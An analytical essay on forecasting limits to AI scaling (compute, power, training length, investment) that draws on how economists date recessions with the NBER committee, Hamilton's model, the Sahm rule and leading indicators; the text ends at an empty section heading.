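Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study commissioned by Google DeepMind, assumes by default that each trend will continue, then examines what might break it. If the trends hold, training compute would grow four- to fivefold a year, and training the largest models of 2030 would take about 10²⁹ operations, a thousand times as many as the largest of 2025. Such a training run would draw about 10 gigawatts and use hardware costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI found no technical obstacle that looked decisive before 2030 and considered investment the largest uncertainty.

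Its forecast that AI developers' revenue would keep growing about threefold a year has already proved too low. OpenAI's revenue tripled in the year to August 2026, according to You and Bye, but Anthropic's grew ninefold during 2025 and then more than tripled in one quarter.

The study's figures also imply a limit on how long training runs can grow faster than the world's installed AI computing power, though the study doesn't calculate it. In 2025, a frontier training run used about 2.5% of that capacity. The study projected that runs would grow four- to fivefold a year and installed capacity only 2.3-fold, so each run's share would keep rising. If we take 26% as the most that one run could use, as in the 2024 study, and assume that runs grow 4.5-fold a year, the formula gives three and a half years, or early 2029. Doubling the maximum share would add only one year. But installed capacity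 roughly tripled in 2025, and if that continued, the date would move to the middle of 2031.

Epoch AI worked through a similar case for whole companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute, and theirs quadruples each year while the total triples, their share will reach 40% in about two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the world more than doubled its spending on AI infrastructure every year. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Even without faster economic growth, AI progress could continue, because flat spending still adds chips each year and the chips keep improving.

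This limit is firmer than the one on power because nobody can own more chips than exist. The total supply can still grow faster than expected.

### Limits set by time

Developers can also increase training compute by training for longer, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months are wasteful. To finish a model by a given date, a developer can start early, or start later with better chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *r*, a run of length *T* does useful work in proportion to

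$$T e^{-rT}$$

which is greatest when *T* is 1/*r*. Epoch AI's estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and the performance that a dollar of hardware buys 1.35-fold. That makes *r* equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.4, and the best length 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, the range is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The length of training runs had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend, runs would reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs had supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so Epoch AI thought compute might grow more slowly after that point unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

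The trend toward longer training runs may already have ended, before the forecast's central date and well short of the limit. *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier training had settled at around two months, instead of the roughly five expected from the trend. The evidence is thin, because developers rarely disclose how long they train. If the reports are right, the earlier power estimate also changes, because it assumed that runs would become three times longer. If runs stayed at 72 days, the length of Llama's, the 2030 model would need about 17 gigawatts instead of 6.

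Construction time is another limit. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the growth of compute would slow because larger computing projects require things that take longer to build. A developer spending less than $30 million can rent chips almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, a data centre costing a few billion dollars takes one to two years, and an investment of $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between the decision to build and the finished product. If investors wait to see the returns on one stage before they pay for the next, the stages get longer. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the lengthening delays would push that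 back to around 2035.

The slowdown isn't visible in spending so far. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI has also brought forward its forecast for at least one large project. It had used Hyperion, a Meta data centre in Louisiana, as an example of a site that would not be ready until late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

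Building a one-gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years, which is close to the forecast. The assumption that investors wait between projects is weaker. Epoch AI's records of Meta's Hyperion site begin in December 2024, ten months before any chips were running at Prometheus, an earlier Meta site. Companies that overlap projects this way can keep growing quickly despite long lead times, but they risk paying for capacity they won't need.

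One sign in the argument's favour is that growth in computing power at the largest sites may soon slow. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 and stood at 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. If Hyperion sets the next major record on schedule, 14 months later, the doubling time over that period will be nearly eleven months. A gigawatt site begun now would probably open too late to change that.

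### What a slowdown would do to capability

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model of how much less capable AI would be if compute grew more slowly, which can't be determined from these ceilings alone. The paper measures capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Time horizon is the length of software task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At a 50% success rate, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

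The model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, *A*:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

The second describes how algorithms improve:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here *E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments. A positive *λ* means that more experiments bring faster progress, and a positive *β* means that each further proportional improvement is harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E* to the power *λ* divided by *A* to the power *β*. That ratio can stay constant only if *A* grows at *λ*/*β* times the rate of *E*. While compute is growing quickly, the growth of *A* settles at that rate within months.

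Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a developer's total research compute, *R*. All three grow at the same rate, and the growth rate of the time horizon becomes

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_R$$

where *γ* is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute, with algorithms held fixed. Between 2018 and 2025 both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at roughly constant rates, which in this model requires *γ* to be constant as well. The growth of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth of compute. If one halves, so does the other.

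Two steadily growing series can't establish this by themselves, because anything else that grew steadily over the same years, such as the number of researchers, would fit about as well. Whitfill and colleagues therefore tested whether *γ* is constant using two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but hardly at all in method. They measured time horizons directly for Llama, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred them from other benchmarks for Qwen.

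If *γ* is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, accounted for 90.6% of the variation in 30 data points (an R² of 0.906). The line flattened at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its larger Llama models on no more text than its smaller ones. Replacing each model's compute with the amount that would have achieved the same loss with the best balance of size and data raised R² to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8.

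The fit is good for such a simple model, but it tests only the first equation, not whether experimental compute drives algorithmic improvement. That improvement accounts for nearly half of the growth under the estimate of *λ*/*β* that Whitfill and colleagues cite for OpenAI.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, as reported in the press. Projected spending stays close to the past trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly. With this slowdown, AI systems first complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they reach the same milestone seven years later than on the old trend. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require has to happen during the slow period. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone expected at the start of 2029 would arrive one year late, and one expected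 at the start of 2032 would arrive four years late.

The remaining flattening at the top of the line would lengthen the delays. When Whitfill and colleagues let *γ* decline as compute grows, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. None of these dates can be scored yet because the projected slowdown hasn't begun.

The second equation assumes that algorithms improve only through experiments, so more or better research labour, human or artificial, has no effect. Whitfill and colleagues say this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems speed up their own improvement without needing more chips. In an appendix, they include human staff, whose numbers at OpenAI had been growing 1.6-fold a year. With that change, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

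That is a small correction, but it assumes that research labour keeps growing at the pace of hiring. On the coefficients in the appendix, growth in labour counts about half as much as equal growth in compute, so AI systems that multiplied a company's research labour could offset much of a slowdown. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The fourfold yearly growth in Anthropic's compute spending doesn't obviously explain the doubling. In this respect, the model's delays are more likely to be too long than too short. Some delay would remain, because AI systems that do research also need chips, and a compute shortage would limit how many a company could run.

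### The condition that is hardest to forecast

The 2033 date for when month-long tasks will become feasible is a conditional forecast, because it assumes that OpenAI's compute follows a particular path. An unconditional forecast must also estimate how likely that path is, and this estimate can matter more than everything else in the model. Suppose that rapid scaling has an 80% chance of lasting until 2030 if investors remain willing to pay for it and a 20% chance if they don't. The overall probability is then 32% for a forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance that investors will remain willing, and 68% for one who thinks there is an 80% chance, even if both agree about the supply of chips and power.

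Most forecasts based on limits don't predict whether this condition will be met. Epoch AI's 2024 study didn't cover investors' decisions. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by about 2029, funding can't sustain the present pace beyond then, and repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute would take until about 2050. This usefully identifies what the trend depends on, but anyone who wants a date still has to judge how likely that success is.

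Investors' willingness to spend is harder to forecast than the physical limits. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so much of the future supply can be predicted from their owners' plans. Investors can change their minds within weeks, and they can also pay for capacity long before it earns anything, so even a correct forecast of AI's abilities would not be enough to predict their spending. Economic theory doesn't narrow the range much. According to Epoch AI's article on lead times, one model of AI investment implies that the world should already be investing $25 trillion in AI, a result the article calls dubious. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

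Spending has been predictable over short periods. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies would make $155.1 billion of capital expenditures in the first quarter, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they made $156.1 billion. But the quarter was already under way, and most of the money must have been committed earlier. Spending in 2030 is harder to forecast because it depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

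## Dating a turning point: how recessions are identified

People might recognise the end of a trend soon after it happens, even if nobody can forecast it. Economists have worked on this problem for recessions since the 1920s. Their record is a test of whether the present state of something complicated can be measured reliably and in time.

### The committee and its criteria

Since 1978 the NBER's Business Cycle Dating Committee, a small group of academic economists, has decided when American recessions began and ended. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* sets out three criteria: depth (how far activity falls), diffusion (how widely the fall spreads across the economy) and duration. A decline must meet each to some degree, but an extreme result on one can make up for a weak result on another. The 2020 recession lasted only two months, but the committee counted it because the fall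 was so deep and broad.

The committee chooses the month of a peak or trough using six monthly series: employment reported by employers, employment reported by households, personal income excluding government transfers, consumer spending, manufacturing and trade sales, and industrial production. Those measured in dollars are adjusted for inflation. The committee gives the series no fixed weights. It also looks at GDP and gross domestic income for its separate quarterly dates. Gross domestic income measures the same output as GDP by adding up incomes instead of spending.

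Newspapers often define a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. The NBER's committee rejects this definition because it relies on one quarterly series and ignores the size of the fall. In 2022, GDP as first published fell for two quarters, but the NBER declared no recession. The Big Picture's *Thinking About the Sahm Rule* (2024) attributes those falls mainly to a drop in net exports and swings in inventories.

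The committee must use judgement when the series disagree. By July 2003 GDP had risen 4.0% from its 2001 low and was well above its earlier peak, but employment had not begun to recover. The committee gave most weight to GDP, as the broadest measure, and dated the end of the recession to November 2001. Another committee could reasonably have waited for employment to recover.

### Accuracy and delay

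The committee has no deadline for dating a turning point. It waits until it has no doubt that one occurred and until statistical agencies have made their routine data revisions.

| Recession | Months from peak to announcement | Months from trough to announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 5 | 12 |
| 1981–82 | 6 | 8 |
| 1990–91 | 9 | 21 |
| 2001 | 8 | 20 |
| 2007–09 | 12 | 15 |
| 2020 | 4 | 15 |

On average, the committee has taken about seven months to announce a peak and fifteen to announce a trough. Activity peaked in July 1990 and reached its trough in March 1991, but the committee did not announce that a recession had begun until 25 April 1991, when it was already over. It announced the recession's end on 22 December 1992, seven weeks after a presidential election. Hamilton (2010), in *Calling Recessions in Real Time*, recalls that Al Gore, then running for vice-president, spoke in October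 1992 of the "worst economic performance since the Great Depression". Hamilton adds that nobody has accused the NBER of timing its announcements for political reasons, but that the pressure to do so exists.

In 2020, as in 1991, the recession had ended before the committee announced its start, and in 2001 the announcement came in the recession's last month. So for half of the recessions since 1980, the committee announced the start too late to help anyone respond during the downturn.

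In return, the committee has never had to change a date, though its predecessors at the NBER did. *NBER Business Cycle Dating* (Romer and Romer, 2019) describes a 1975 review that moved three peaks by a month each and one trough by three months. An unchanged date could still be wrong, because there is no independent record of the true date to check it against. Romer and Romer, both committee members when they wrote, think some of the later dates also deserve another look.

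### Figures that change afterwards

Agencies publish first estimates of output before they have complete information, then correct them, sometimes for years. Real-time data, the figures as they stood on the day of a judgement, can therefore be very different from the figures in today's databases.

The 2001 recession is the clearest example. On 30 January 2002, two months after it ended, the published GDP figures for 2001 gave only a weak sign of trouble. By late 2002 the agency had revised them to show three successive quarters of decline, which Hamilton says would have looked unambiguously like a recession. The figures have since been revised again, and according to the NBER, the recession no longer includes two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. The two-quarter definition would therefore have identified a recession in the late 2002 data but not in today's.

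Data revisions can also move the date of a turning point. Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell, who set many of the NBER's early dates, first placed the trough of the 1937–38 recession in May 1938, largely because three of their broadest series reached their lows that month. The compilers later revised those series, shifting the lows towards June and July, and the NBER eventually moved the trough to June.

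Faster computers have not removed the problem of data revisions. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) reports that an annual revision lowered American industrial production by about 1.4 percentage points relative to January 2025. At about the same time, the estimate of GDP growth for the third quarter of 2026 rose by 0.9 points, to an annual rate of 4.2%. Neither change to these two main series reflected new events in the economy.

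### "Measurement without theory"

Mitchell helped found the NBER in 1920 and became its first research director. He believed economists should measure business cycles before trying to explain them. He expected explanations to follow if economists knew which activities rose and fell together and which moved first.

That programme needed a list of dates, and the NBER published its first one in 1929. In Romer and Romer's reconstruction of the method, Mitchell's colleague Willard Thorp first compiled annals of business conditions from contemporary accounts. The researchers checked these against broad statistical indexes to find an interval that probably contained the turn. They then compared the turning points of the more important monthly series and chose a month. Burns and Mitchell later admitted that they had set most of the dates "in something of a hurry".

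Their 1946 book, *Measuring Business Cycles*, gave rules for finding cycles in a single series. A full cycle had to last at least 15 months, and its swings had to be at least as large as those of the smallest cycle the researchers had already accepted. If a series stayed flat at the top, the peak was the last month of the plateau. For the economy as a whole, the book defined a cycle as an expansion in many activities at about the same time, followed by a similarly widespread contraction. Under this definition, cycles recur but not at regular intervals.

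In a 1947 review, the economist Tjalling Koopmans called Burns and Mitchell's approach "measurement without theory". He argued that they had no hypothesis about what causes economic fluctuations, and so no basis for deciding which features to measure. Romer and Romer reply that economists understood very little about the causes when Mitchell began. The early researchers showed that sharp downturns repeatedly interrupt normal growth, which gave later theorists something definite to explain.

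The reply describes the history fairly, but Romer and Romer also accept part of the criticism. They propose that the NBER define a recession as a large, rapid rise in economic slack, meaning workers and equipment that the economy could normally employ but doesn't. The present definition requires activity to fall, which works well only if normal growth is steady and clearly positive. In Japan, where normal growth is below 1% a year, small fluctuations can push GDP down. Romer and Romer count four possible Japanese recessions between 2012 and 2018 under the present definition, and unemployment did not rise in any of them.

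Fast growth creates the opposite problem, because the present definition would miss typical AI slowdowns, in which a series keeps rising. In 1972 another NBER economist, Solomon Fabricant, considered counting a sustained drop in growth relative to the long-term trend as a recession. A definition like his would suit AI better, but it requires some theory of what the normal trend is.

The list of series has also changed a great deal. In 1936 Burns and Mitchell named forty, including pig iron production and freight car loadings. Unemployment was prominent in the early postwar lists, but a 1975 review reclassified it as a lagging indicator. Several series used to be in current dollars, which can hide a recession when prices rise fast. The NBER has relied entirely on measures of real activity only since 1978.

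### Hamilton's two-state model

Koopmans's criticism raises the question of whether recessions are a real category or a convenient label. In 1989 the economist James Hamilton devised a statistical model that helps answer this question and can also date recessions without a committee. The model assumes that the economy is in one of two states each quarter, that growth varies around a different average in each state, and that the chance of switching depends only on the current state.

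The NBER assigned 45 quarters between 1947 and mid-2004 to recessions. GDP growth averaged −1.2% at an annual rate in those quarters, compared with 4.5% in expansions. But Hamilton notes in *The Econbrowser Recession Indicator Index* that GDP grew in 19 of the recession quarters and fell in 10 of the expansion quarters, so the sign of one quarter's growth is a poor guide to whether the economy is in recession.

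About 20% of all the quarters were in recessions. If *f*ᴿ(*y*) measures how common growth of *y* is in recessions and *f*ᴱ(*y*) how common it is in expansions, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a recession as

$$P(\text{recession}\mid y)=\frac{0.2\,f_R(y)}{0.2\,f_R(y)+0.8\,f_E(y)}$$

Suppose growth this quarter is 1.0% and we know nothing else. That rate is about equally common in recessions and expansions, so the probability of a recession is 21%, almost the same as the 20% we started with.

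Now suppose we also know that growth in the previous quarter was 6.0%. From that figure alone, the chance that the economy was in recession then is 7.4%. A recession continues into the next quarter 78% of the time, and an expansion gives way to a recession 5% of the time. Before we see the new figure, the chance of a recession this quarter is

$$0.074\times0.78+0.926\times0.05=0.10$$

We replace 0.2 with 0.10 and 0.8 with 0.90 in the formula. Growth of 1.0% then gives an 11% probability of recession. If the previous quarter had almost certainly been a recession, the same growth would give about 79%, so a single weak reading is hard to interpret without knowing what came before it.

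Romer and Romer fitted the model to GDP growth from 1947 to 2019 without using the NBER's dates. It separated a common state with average growth of 3.9% from a rare one with average growth of −1.6%. The rare state accounted for 14% of the time and lasted 3.3 quarters on average, and its quarters corresponded closely to the NBER's recessions. This is strong evidence that recessions are not an arbitrary category, though it doesn't identify the causes that Koopmans wanted.

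Recognising recessions as they happen is harder. When Hamilton and Marcelle Chauvet repeated the exercise with real-time data, the results were considerably less reliable. They therefore recommended waiting for one more quarter of data before judging a given quarter. On Hamilton's website, a recession begins when the resulting probability of recession rises above 67% and ends when it falls below 33%.

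Hamilton has published the index since July 2005. It has signalled the start of a recession twice, in January 2009 and July 2020, each time about two months after the NBER. It has signalled the end twice, in April 2010 and January 2021, each time about five months or more before the NBER. Four announcements are a small sample, but the difference makes sense because the NBER's committee takes about twice as long to announce troughs as peaks, which gives the index more time to signal first.

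The late call in 2009 resulted from the data rather than an error in the calculation. The GDP figures available in October 2008 showed growth of 0.9% and 2.8% in the first two quarters of that year, so the index stood at only 46.9% in the middle of a financial crisis. When the pandemic hit, GDP fell so sharply in the second quarter of 2020 that the figure would have distorted the model's estimates of ordinary recessions, so Hamilton stopped updating those estimates.

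### Combining several series

GDP is quarterly, so monthly series might show a turning point earlier. In 2008 Chauvet and Jeremy Piger compared two ways of using monthly series on real-time data. The first extended the two-state model to a common cycle estimated from employment, income, sales and industrial production. The second turned Burns and Mitchell's search for peaks and troughs in individual series into a formal procedure. Hamilton reports that the second did reasonably well but the first did better.

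Piger had been posting the first model's probabilities online since August 2006, so the recession of 2007–09 tested the model in real time. The probability was 99.2% for September 2008 but fell to 16.1% for October, after industrial production and income had picked up, although the recession still had eight months to run. Chauvet and Piger had anticipated such swings, and their rule required three consecutive months above 80% before declaring a recession.

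By that rule, they would have announced in January 2009 that a recession had begun in February 2008, a month after the NBER announced a peak in December 2007. They would have announced in January 2010 that a recovery had begun in July 2009. That date agrees with the NBER's trough of June 2009, which the NBER announced eight months later. As with Hamilton's index, the lead over the NBER came at the end of the recession.

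Adding more data series doesn't always add much information. Hamilton and Michael Owyang built a model from employment growth in 48 American states. In April 2008, eight months before the NBER announced the recession, Hamilton published the model's result, which was that the whole country was almost certainly in recession. The result was right, but he says he wouldn't trust the method in future. The model treated the states' data as almost independent evidence, though many of the same forces affect all the states. The same mistake would be easy to make with AI benchmarks, many of which test overlapping skills.

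### The Sahm rule

The economist Claudia Sahm wanted a signal that a government could act on early in a recession. Her *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, written when she worked at the Federal Reserve, proposed that the government automatically send everyone a payment once unemployment had risen by half a percentage point. Making the payments automatic was meant to save time. In 2008 the US tax authority estimated it would need 60 days just to program its systems after Congress had settled the details of such a payment.

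The rule uses one series. If *ū* is the average unemployment rate over three months, the indicator is

$$S_t=\bar{u}_t-\min(\bar{u}_{t-1},\ldots,\bar{u}_{t-12})$$

A Sahm Rule reading of 0.50 percentage points or more signals the start of a recession. Unemployment suits this purpose because agencies publish it monthly and, as the notes to Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* explain, hardly revise it except for small changes in the seasonal adjustment. The rule therefore avoids much of the trouble caused by revisions to GDP.

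New unemployment figures triggered the Sahm rule on 2 August 2024. According to DataSetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained*, the three-month average unemployment rate had risen from a low of 3.60% to 4.13%, a reading of 0.53. But unemployment can rise because people lose jobs or because more people start looking for them, and Fortune (2024) cites Sahm's explanation that the rule doesn't distinguish between the two. The investment firm Alpha Architect attributes the July increase to labour force growth, not job losses. Sahm herself doubted that a recession had begun, as Daniel (2024) reported in *This recession indicator is flashing red*.

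The signal was almost certainly a false alarm. The indicator had fallen to 0.27 by February 2025, and EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026) puts it at 0.00. By April 2026, twenty months after the signal, the NBER had declared no recession for 2024 or 2025, and its committee has never taken more than twelve months to announce a peak. Under Sahm's proposal, the government would have responded to the signal by paying out 0.7% of GDP, roughly $200 billion, in stimulus.

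Some economists had expected the rule to fail. In July 2024 The Big Picture warned that it might trigger while jobs caught up with a larger supply of workers. These economists could discount the signal because they understood why unemployment was rising. Koopmans was right on this point, since a threshold fitted to past recessions can't take the cause into account.

A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but increase the delay and the risk of a miss, an event with no signal before it. The policy group Employ America points out that designers usually choose thresholds to avoid false alarms, so a reading below the threshold doesn't mean the risk is zero. It considers such rules useful for responding to a recession but much less useful for preventing one.

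### What AI would need

The committee and the mechanical methods all depend on an agreed reference series, a definition of the event, and enough past events to show what one looks like. For AI, the definition would be the easiest of the three to supply, since researchers could agree on how far growth must slow and for how long.

People who track AI progress have not agreed on a reference series. Capability, training compute and spending can move in different directions, as they did when OpenAI released GPT-5, and there are several competing measures of capability alone. The NBER also faces conflicting indicators when it dates recessions, but people accept its decision. Romer and Romer value a single arbiter partly because it prevents anyone from choosing dates to suit an agenda. AI has no such body, and many of the people who announce that progress has sped up or stalled have money or reputations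 at stake.

Past events are the hardest to supply, because nobody can create them by agreement. Chauvet and Hamilton had ten completed recessions. In AI, the best-documented shifts are in different series and went in opposite directions. Growth in chip sales slowed after 2023, while progress in capability sped up from about September 2024.

One could in principle fit Hamilton's model to a capability index, but estimating how long each phase tends to last would require data with repeated switches between phases. Suppose the faster phase has now lasted nine quarters. If it had only a 72% chance of continuing each quarter, a run of nine would still occur about 5% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with any chance from about 72% to 100%, which means the average length of such a phase could be anything from about three and a half quarters to indefinite.

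A researcher can still test one series for a change that has already happened. Epoch AI did this for capability, with a delay about as long as the NBER's in announcing the end of the 2001 recession.

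## Leading indicators and their record

Economists usually confirm a recession only months after it starts, so a series that reliably turned before the economy would be valuable. Mitchell and Burns published a first list of such series in 1938, after the US Treasury asked how to tell when the recession of 1937–38 was ending. The American government later combined similar series into an index, which the Conference Board, a business research organisation, took over in the 1990s.

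### How the Leading Economic Index works

The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index® (LEI) for the US Declined in June* (2026) lists ten components.

| Type | Components |
|---|---|
| Labour market | Average weekly hours in manufacturing; new claims for unemployment insurance |
| Orders | Manufacturers' new orders for consumer goods and materials; their new orders for capital goods, excluding defence and aircraft; the ISM index of new orders, from a survey of purchasing managers |
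| Housing | Permits to build new homes |
| Financial markets | S&P 500 share prices; the Leading Credit Index; the ten-year Treasury yield minus the federal funds rate |
| Expectations | Consumers' expectations of business conditions |

Some of these series lead because of the sequence in which firms do things. Employers tend to cut hours before they cut jobs, and factories receive orders before they fill them. Share prices and consumer expectations lead only if investors and households correctly guess what is coming.

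Share prices can move 5% in a month, while the length of the working week hardly changes. To stop the volatile components from swamping the rest, the Conference Board gives them less weight. The index's change in month *t* is

$$\Delta_t=\sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i x_{i,t},\qquad w_i=\frac{1/s_i}{\sum_j 1/s_j}$$

where *x* is usually the component's percentage change and *s* is the standard deviation of those changes. A rise in unemployment claims counts as a negative. The monthly changes accumulate into an index set to 100 in 2016.

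The Conference Board interprets falls in the index with a rule it calls the 3Ds, for duration, depth and diffusion. The rule signals a recession when two conditions hold in the same month:

- The diffusion index for the past six months is at or below 50. A reading below 50 means that most components are weakening.
- The LEI's growth over those six months, at an annual rate, is below −4.3%. That is a fall of about 2.2% in half a year.

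The Conference Board re-estimates the growth threshold from time to time. The threshold was −4.4% in its *LEI for the U.S. Inched Down in December* (2024) and −4.1% in its *Leading Economic Index® (LEI) for the US Declined in June* (2025). A six-month fall of 2.15% would have met the growth condition in 2025 but not in 2026. These changes are too small to affect the signals discussed below, but a chart of past signals redrawn with the latest threshold and revised data does not show what readers saw at the time.

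According to the Conference Board, the LEI turns about seven months before the economy on average. The 3Ds rule gives less warning because the index has to fall some way first. If the LEI levels off and then drops by 0.5% a month, it takes five months to meet the rule's growth condition. Publication takes about three more weeks, which leaves little more than a month of warning.

### Two signals and no recession

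In December 2022 the Conference Board's Leading Economic Index (LEI) was falling steeply, and *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* (Ozyildirim, 2022) gave the Board's forecast that a recession would begin around the end of 2022 or early in 2023. No recession came, but in January 2024 the index was still signalling one, having fallen 4.3% in the first half of 2023 and 2.9% in the second. The Board then expected GDP to shrink in the second and third quarters of 2024. It withdrew the recession signal in February, and GDP grew in both quarters.

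The forecast date moved by more than a year while the warning stayed the same, which makes the forecast hard to score. According to the NBER, postwar American expansions have lasted 64.2 months on average. At that average, if the chance of a recession were the same every month, one would begin within five years about 61% of the time, so a warning with no deadline will probably come true eventually.

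The Conference Board also publishes a Coincident Economic Index, built from employment, income, sales and industrial production. It rose by 0.8% in the first half of 2023 and 1.1% in the second. Anyone who watched this index instead of the leading one would have judged the economy correctly throughout the year.

The second recession signal began in April 2025. In July, the Conference Board reported that the June figures had triggered it for a third consecutive month. The LEI had fallen 2.8% in six months, or 5.5% at an annual rate. This time the Conference Board expected growth to slow to 1.6% for the year but did not forecast a recession.

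The NBER's table of recessions, as it stood in August 2026, ends with the one of February to April 2020, so the 2022 signal was a false alarm. The 2025 signal was almost certainly one too. This is slightly less certain because a seven-month lead would put the peak around November 2025, and the NBER's committee has taken up to a year to announce a peak. But the coincident index rose in both of the following half-years, and a second measure of output given by Econbrowser, which averages the spending and income figures, grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026.

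By mid-2026 the Conference Board's Leading Economic Index (LEI) had fallen only 0.3% in six months and was well above its threshold. The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index® (LEI) for the US Inched Up in April* (2026) had already described a recession as unlikely. BFM Bourse's *USA : Les indicateurs avancés du Conference Board en repli en octobre* reports that the index slipped in October after a flat September.

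The index's past values have also changed. The Conference Board first put June 2025 at 98.8, but the levels and growth rates it published a year later imply about 100.5. It updates only the latest six months during the year, then recalculates the whole history in an annual revision. A higher level does not necessarily change the growth rates that the rule depends on, but a researcher who tests the rule on today's data is using figures that were not available in 2025.

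### Tests with the data of the day

Diebold and Rudebusch's *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index* (1991) tested whether the index improved forecasts of industrial production. It helped when they used revised data, but much of the improvement disappeared when they reconstructed the index as originally published and used only the data available to forecasters at the time.

Revised figures were only part of the reason. The compilers also changed the index's components and weights after seeing how earlier versions had performed, then recalculated its past values. This practice continued after the test. In 2012 the Conference Board replaced the money supply with the Leading Credit Index and recalculated the LEI back to 1990, so the current index's record in the 2007–09 recession partly reflects hindsight.

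The economists James Stock and Mark Watson built a more sophisticated index in the late 1980s. According to Hamilton, they assumed that industrial production, income, sales and employment all follow one hidden cycle, but that each also moves partly on its own. They defined a recession as a particular nine-month pattern in that cycle, chosen to match the NBER's recession dates as closely as possible. A second version added leading indicators, some of them newly discovered, to forecast the chance of a recession three and six months ahead.

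Both versions fitted past recessions very well, and in 1988 Stock and Watson began sending out monthly recession probabilities. The forecasting version failed to predict the 1990 recession. One of their best new indicators, the gap between the interest rates on commercial paper (short-term company debt) and Treasury bills, had jumped before every recession in their sample but changed little in 1990. In 2001, the original six-month forecast peaked at 35% in October, a month before that recession ended. An alternative version without interest rates stayed below 20% all year.

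The version that estimated current conditions did much better. By November 1990 it had indicated that a recession was under way, five months before the NBER announced it. On 3 July 2001 Stock and Watson reported a 76% probability that the economy had been in recession in May, and the NBER did not announce that recession until November. This is some of the best evidence for preferring state indicators to forecasts, since the same economists used the same framework for both tasks. But the evidence covers only two recessions, and in 1990 the model underestimated how long the recession would last.

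### The yield curve

Many later researchers turned to a simpler indicator, the yield curve. Long-term government bonds normally pay more interest than short-term ones. When they pay less, the yield curve is inverted. An inversion usually means that investors expect the central bank to cut interest rates, which it tends to do when the economy weakens.

In 2006 Jonathan Wright, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, estimated the chance that any of the next four quarters would be in recession as

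$$P=\Phi\left(-2.17-0.76\,(i_{10y}-i_{3m})+0.35\,i_{ff}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. The terms in brackets are the ten-year and three-month Treasury yields, and the last term is the federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the Federal Reserve controls. With a ten-year yield of 4.6%, a three-month yield of 5.0% and a federal funds rate of 5.25%, the formula gives a probability of 49%. With the same inversion and a federal funds rate of 2%, it gives 12%, because Wright found that inversions matter more when interest rates are high.

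That adjustment was part of the debate at the time. When the curve inverted in August 2006, the three-month rate was lower than before any recession since 1960, and many observers thought this weakened the warning. The website Political Calculations posted the model's probability of a recession every week. It peaked at 50% on 4 April 2007, then fell steadily to 10% on 20 August 2008, just before what Hamilton calls one of the worst six-month periods in half a century.

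The 2007 reading of 50% was better than it looks, because that is about three times the usual chance and the recession began within the following year. The 2008 reading was very misleading because the Federal Reserve had cut its rate from 5.25% to 2% in response to the crisis. Lower short-term rates reduce the model's probability by steepening the curve and by lowering the last term.

The ten-year yield then fell below the two-year yield in July 2022 and stayed there for about two years. In June 2023 the ten-year yield was about 3.75%, the three-month yield 5.4% and the federal funds rate 5.1%. For those values, Wright's formula gives a recession probability of 81%. No recession followed, yet this reading was much higher than any the model gave before what was then the worst postwar recession. An 81% forecast should fail about a fifth of the time, so one failure does not prove it wrong, but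 the two episodes together give little reason to trust the formula's exact probabilities.

By November 2026 the yield curve was sloping upwards again. EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals across four measures* (2026) put the ten-year yield 0.29 percentage points above the two-year yield, and the gap had not been negative in the previous two years.

### What professional forecasters foresaw

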